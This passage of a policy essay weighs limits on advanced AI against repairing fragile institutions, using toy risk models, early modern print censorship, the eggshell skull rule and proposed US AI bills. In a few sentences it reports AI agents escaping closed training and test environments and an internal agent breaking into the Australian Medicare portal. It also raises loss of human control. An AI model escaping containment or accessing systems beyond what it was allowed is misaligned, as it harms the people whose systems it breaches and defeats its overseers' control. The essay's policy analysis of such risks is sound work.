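In the amplifier world, each remedy also makes the other less valuable. If a fragile country halves the AI hazard (a = 0.5), its risk falls to 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 4 = 7.5%. Repairing its institutions would then lower the risk to 1.5%, a reduction of 6 percentage points instead of 10. If it repairs its institutions first, removing the AI hazard lowers the risk by only 1 point. In the independent-cause world, neither remedy changes how much the other reduces the risk.

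This matters most to countries that have no leading AI company and little influence over those that do. Such a country could save 10 points by itself in the amplifier world but only 2 in the independent-cause world, where the rest would depend on companies and regulators elsewhere. If AI also creates fragility, removing the hazard would save more than 9 points, because some of the fragility would never arise.

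### Cost, delay and the chance of success

No government can eliminate the AI hazard or completely repair its institutions. Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. Limits on AI would have a 40% chance of halving the hazard after two years. Institutional repair would have a 50% chance of halving fragility after five years.

| | Amplifier world | Independent-cause world |
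|---|---|---|
| Limits: points saved if they work | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Repair: points saved if it works | 5 | 1 |
| Limits: average saving, allowing for failure | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Repair: average saving, allowing for failure | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Limits: chance of ten years without catastrophe | 33% | 33% |
| Repair: chance of ten years without catastrophe | 32% | 29% |

With neither programme, the chance of ten years without catastrophe is 28%. These yearly risks are far higher than anyone would estimate for most real countries, but they make the effect of delay easy to see. If both programmes took effect immediately in the amplifier world, the chance would be 38% with repair and 35% with limits, but the delays put limits slightly ahead.

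If we ignore delay, the government should choose repair only if it is more than 65% confident that it is in the amplifier world. That threshold depends on invented chances of success, and nobody knows the real ones well. If repair cost twice as much as limits, the same money might buy half as much repair, and limits would be the better choice in both worlds. But better courts and tested backups also help in floods and ordinary bank failures, while limits on AI may take away some of its benefits.

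### Limits on the technology

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. First, AI companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligent systems may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Second, a company should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold.

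Their argument does not require AI to have bad goals. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that people might be unable to control a system "vastly beyond our understanding", even if its developers aligned it perfectly.

In the earlier Elo example, sound institutions made a large difference against moderately strong AI systems but hardly any against the strongest. Limiting AI's lead over people could therefore keep AI in the range where sound institutions still protect them. At any one moment, the benefits of limiting AI and repairing institutions may partly overlap, but over time limits can keep those repairs from becoming worthless.

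Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a common measure of capability. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. But two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in how well they carry out long tasks, depending on their later training and the tools they can use. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore do little to restrain the agents that people worry about most.

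Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal, is too dismissive in calling it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI reports that it paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from its closed training environment, and that the pause set it back against its competitors. But it also argues that cautious developers will fall behind without shared rules. If that is right, voluntary pauses are unlikely to last.

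Members of the US Congress have drafted laws that would supply some of the missing parts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a House Republican, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any use, even internal. The Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is looser and sets no binding federal safety standards.

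Testing before internal use matters because the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was internal. A rule covering only public releases would not have applied to it. The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much it spends on the inputs used to build them, and require meaningful human oversight. That would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research.

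The sponsors gave their reasons in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Representative Sara Jacobs's office. Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself", and says AI companies now write their own rules even as their models break out of test environments. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, wants companies to show they have prepared properly before powerful systems go into wide use. These are all ways to reduce *a*, the AI hazard in the formula, and they would be worth having whether AI causes catastrophe or amplifies existing fragility.

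### Resilience and reform

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limits will become less effective over time. Training GPT-3, a language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A fixed limit would apply to more and more small developers, and perhaps eventually to individuals. People can also strip safeguards from some models, and models can leak.

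If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that took $1 billion to train would cost $1 million six years later. A limit that only the largest companies can exceed today would then have to bind thousands of organizations. On these assumptions, a limit would give protection for several years, which could be long enough to prepare.

Bernardi and colleagues want society to use that time to adapt, meaning to reduce the harm from a given AI capability once people have it. They describe three ways to adapt, using the example of phishing emails that trick staff into revealing passwords. A company can avoid an attack by making its employees' names and addresses harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to spot the emails. It can also limit the damage from a successful attack by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand. For attacks on infrastructure, the remedies include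 backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and adapting to the warming that happens anyway. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Nobody appears to have a comparable figure for AI.

Adaptation is broader than the repair considered in the two-world comparison. Repair brings a fragile country up to the standard of today's best-run countries, while adaptation can raise that standard. In the independent-cause world, AI agents would bring down even today's best banks, but a new kind of defence, perhaps run by other AI systems, might save them, which would lower c in the formula. The 2 points that repair saves in that world are therefore a poor estimate of what adaptation could do there.

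Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make resilience central to their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to transform society but think the pace will depend more on people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. They object to leaders of AI companies who treat institutions as obstacles that superintelligence will sweep away, to critics of those companies who make slowing AI the main defence, and to people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They argue, for example, that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years, so somebody needs to ask how to make trials faster.

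They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, and they consider resilience the most neglected. They have started a research organization, STABL, to study what delays AI's benefits and how to reform institutions.

The argument about pace is more convincing for benefits than for harms. A hospital has to approve an AI system, train its staff and change its routines before patients gain anything, but an AI agent can attack the hospital even if it has never adopted AI. Slow institutions may therefore delay the good effects of AI without delaying the bad ones, which makes reform more urgent and the slow pace of adoption less reassuring. Even if AI becomes too widely available to limit, resilience may not be enough to replace limits. If advanced AI is an independent cause of catastrophe,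 we might have no good defence of either kind.

Later work has tried to measure resilience. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) distinguishes the capacity to cope with a shock, to adjust over the longer term and to change a system fundamentally. These capacities can conflict. A bank that spends all its money keeping an old payment system running may cope well with a shock but have no money left to replace the system. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to companies and AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats resilience as an extra layer of defence for when technical safeguards fail, but describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

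Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American power, water and other critical services are coming to rely on AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

### Censorship and religious settlements

Some early modern rulers limited what printers could produce, while others tried to settle the conflict that printed books were making worse.

| Policy | What it acted on | What it achieved |
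|---|---|---|
| Leo X's order on prior approval, 1515 | Printers throughout the Catholic world | Very little in Germany |
| French ban on all printing, 1535 | Printers in France | Lasted about six weeks |
| Papal and Spanish Indexes of banned books, from the 1550s | Authors, printers and readers | Helped keep Italy and Spain Catholic |
| English licensing, 1538–1695, with gaps | Printers in England | Worked while the government had authority |
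| Peace of Augsburg, 1555 | Religious conflict in the Empire | 63 years without a general religious war there |
| Peace of Westphalia, 1648 | The same conflict | No later religious war there on that scale |

In May 1515 Pope Leo X forbade anyone to print a book until the local bishop and inquisitor had examined it and signed their approval, free of charge and without delay. Offenders would have their books publicly burned, pay 100 ducats towards building St Peter's in Rome, stop printing for a year and face excommunication. Printers in four cities had still published Luther by the end of 1517.

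The emperor banned Luther's works in 1521, but Luther's own prince did not enforce the ban, and German printers produced millions of pamphlets over the next few years. A printer who lost his business in one territory could often find customers in another. The ban failed in Germany partly because the country was politically divided, which also helped the Reformation succeed.

In January 1535 Francis I of France, angered by Protestant posters, banned all printing. He soon suspended the ban because his government and scholars needed printers too. Religious wars still broke out in France a generation later.

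Censorship worked better in Italy and Spain, where an Inquisition enforced it and rulers wanted it to succeed. But it also did serious harm, because the Index of Forbidden Books, the Church's list of works that Catholics must not read, covered science too. The Church banned Galileo's *Dialogue* on the motion of the earth in 1633, but a press in Strasbourg issued a Latin translation two years later, so readers in Italy lost more than readers elsewhere. Bernardi and colleagues make the same point about AI, arguing that blocking a model's knowledge of viruses to stop terrorists would also hinder scientists who study disease.

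England's licensing of print depended on the Crown's authority, and it broke down in the early 1640s when the Crown lost that authority. Parliament required licences again in 1643, but this did not stop the flood of pamphlets. Licensing was therefore weakest when the government needed it most. Parliament let the last licensing law lapse in 1695, after it had curbed the king's powers and granted most Protestants freedom of worship. England did not return to civil war, although supporters of the deposed Stuart kings rebelled in 1715 and 1745. This is what we would expect if print amplified existing fragility, though one country's history can't prove it.

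The Peace of Augsburg let each prince in the Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism, and let subjects who disagreed sell their property and leave. German printers produced more books in the following decades, yet the Empire avoided a general religious war until 1618. France, which also had busy presses, fought a series of civil wars from 1562 to 1598. The comparison is imperfect because the French Crown was unusually weak after Henry II died in 1559.

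Augsburg also gave no legal protection to Calvinists, who became a powerful party in the Empire before 1618. Westphalia included them. It also made the situation in 1624 the standard for which church could worship in most places, so a prince who converted could no longer force his subjects to follow. And it stopped either side from outvoting the other on religion in the Empire's assembly. Print continued to grow after the peace, with a Leipzig printer starting a daily newspaper in 1650, but this did not bring back the war.

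These settlements took decades of conflict to produce, and exhaustion may explain some of their success. They still suggest that changing the rules of a conflict can greatly reduce the damage a technology does, even as the technology keeps spreading. Limits seem to need an authority that can enforce them. Such limits should be easier to enforce on AI than they were on print, because a few companies now build the most capable AI systems, while more than 200 European cities had presses in the sixteenth century. That advantage will shrink if Bernardi and colleagues are right about costs.

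The comparison fails for AI systems with goals of their own. Catholic and Lutheran princes could make peace because each side wanted security and had some reason to keep its promises. People might have nothing to offer an AI system that could take what it wanted. Here only agreements among people, such as a pact between governments not to build such systems, resemble the settlements of 1555 and 1648.

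### Whether repair is too slow

A critic could reasonably say that institutional repair will arrive too late to help, because societies can take decades to adapt and AI changes much faster than that. Thirty-eight years passed between Luther's challenge to indulgences and the Peace of Augsburg, and Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely known.

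Delay can greatly reduce the value of repair. In the Elo example, repairing institutions while AI is rated 2000 cuts a country's chance of defeat from 91% to 50%. If AI reaches 2400 before the repairs are finished, the same work cuts it only from 99% to 91%. Some harms also can't be undone. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of mass unemployment, which could make a society too unstable to carry out the reforms that would have helped earlier.

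But governments are slow to impose limits too. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to begin. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, admits that Congress failed to regulate social media and is still failing. Limiting AI by law requires a competent legislature and regulator, so it also depends partly on institutional repair.

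Some repairs are much faster than others. A bank can test its backups within weeks, and a hospital can rehearse working without its computers in a day, but restoring trust in courts or a central bank may take a generation. This is a good reason to start with the fast repairs and use limits on AI to gain time for the slow ones, but not to give up on repair.

### Whether blaming fragility excuses developers

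If AI mostly amplifies existing weaknesses, a developer could blame a disaster on the victims' weak institutions. Many people in the American car industry used a similar defence in the 1950s, blaming crashes on "the nut behind the wheel", and Congress did not require safer cars until 1966. An AI company that funds projects to make society more resilient may also have an interest in drawing attention away from its products. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* describes many people building a "resilience ecosystem", though the company has also proposed limits on itself.

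The excuse is bad because a developer can be responsible for harm even when it depends on the victim's weakness. In 1891 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered the case of a schoolboy who lightly kicked a classmate's shin. The classmate had an earlier injury there and lost the use of his leg. The court said that a wrongdoer is liable for all injuries resulting directly from a wrongful act, whether or not he could have foreseen them. Lawyers call this the eggshell skull rule. Under it, a person who injures someone with an unusually thin skull must pay for the whole injury.

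Excusing developers from liability for the damage that a country's fragility adds would also make disasters more likely. Suppose an AI agent would do $1 billion of damage in a sound country and $9 billion in a fragile one, and a $3 billion safeguard would prevent both. A developer liable for the full $10 billion would install the safeguard, but one liable only for the damage a sound country would have suffered would owe $1 billion for each country, or $2 billion in total, and would save money by leaving it out.

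Complete liability also has a drawback, because a bank sure of compensation has less reason to repair its flaws. Many legal systems address this by reducing the damages awarded to careless victims. The classmate did nothing wrong by having a bad leg, but the banks in the invented collapse ignored known flaws for ten years. A court could hold the developer liable to the savers and still make the banks bear part of the cost.

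The proposed SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a separate House draft that would make it easier to sue developers. Liability isn't enough for the largest risks, because no company could pay for the damage from a civil war, and nobody could sue after a permanent loss of human control. Governments need rules for these risks that apply before the harm happens.

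### Measures that help in both worlds

A government that doesn't know whether advanced AI causes catastrophe independently or amplifies existing fragility can begin with measures that are useful in either case, such as faster patching. If AI is an amplifier, faster patching helps neglected organizations catch up, as it would have helped PHP's maintainers, who left a flaw open for about two years. If AI is an independent cause, even the best-run organizations have flaws that only AI can find, and they are exposed until they install a fix.

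Suppose attackers need 10 days after a flaw becomes public to build a working attack, and an organization takes 30 days to install the patch. The organization is exposed for 20 days. Patching in 12 days would cut that to 2 days, a reduction of 90%. If AI lets attackers build the attack in a single day, the same improvement cuts the exposure from 29 days to 11, or by 62%. Faster patching is still well worth pursuing, but organizations will need it just to keep their exposure from growing, and hurried patches can cause outages.

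Independent audits of AI developers reduce the hazard itself, so they are valuable to a fragile country whether advanced AI causes catastrophe or amplifies existing fragility. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Independent organizations would also check models under the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, while government staff would do so under the SAFE AI Act. Who chooses and pays the auditor matters. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. An auditor also needs access to the evidence and the freedom to publish unfavorable findings.

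Incident reporting helps other organizations defend themselves before the same thing happens to them. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing the law to matter well beyond the state. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach after documenting it. A 15-day rule for informing victims would have shortened that delay by two weeks. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, because reporting rules depend on monitoring to detect incidents first.

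Incident reports can also help show whether advanced AI causes catastrophe or amplifies existing fragility, provided they describe the victims as well as the AI system. If reports included failed attacks and recorded each organization's defences, researchers could check whether the same agents did much less damage to well-run organizations. Bernardi and colleagues add that shared reports could reveal patterns too scattered for any single institution to notice.

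We can estimate the value of that information. Suppose a government thinks the two worlds are equally likely and can afford only one of the programmes described above. Ignoring delay, limits save an average of 1.8 points of risk a year in either world. Repair saves 2.5 points in the amplifier world and 0.5 in the independent-cause world, or 1.5 on average, so the government should choose limits. If it could find out which world it was in, it would choose repair in the amplifier world and limits in the other, saving 2.15 points on average. Settling the dispute would therefore save an extra 0.35 points a year, about a fifth of what limits achieve.
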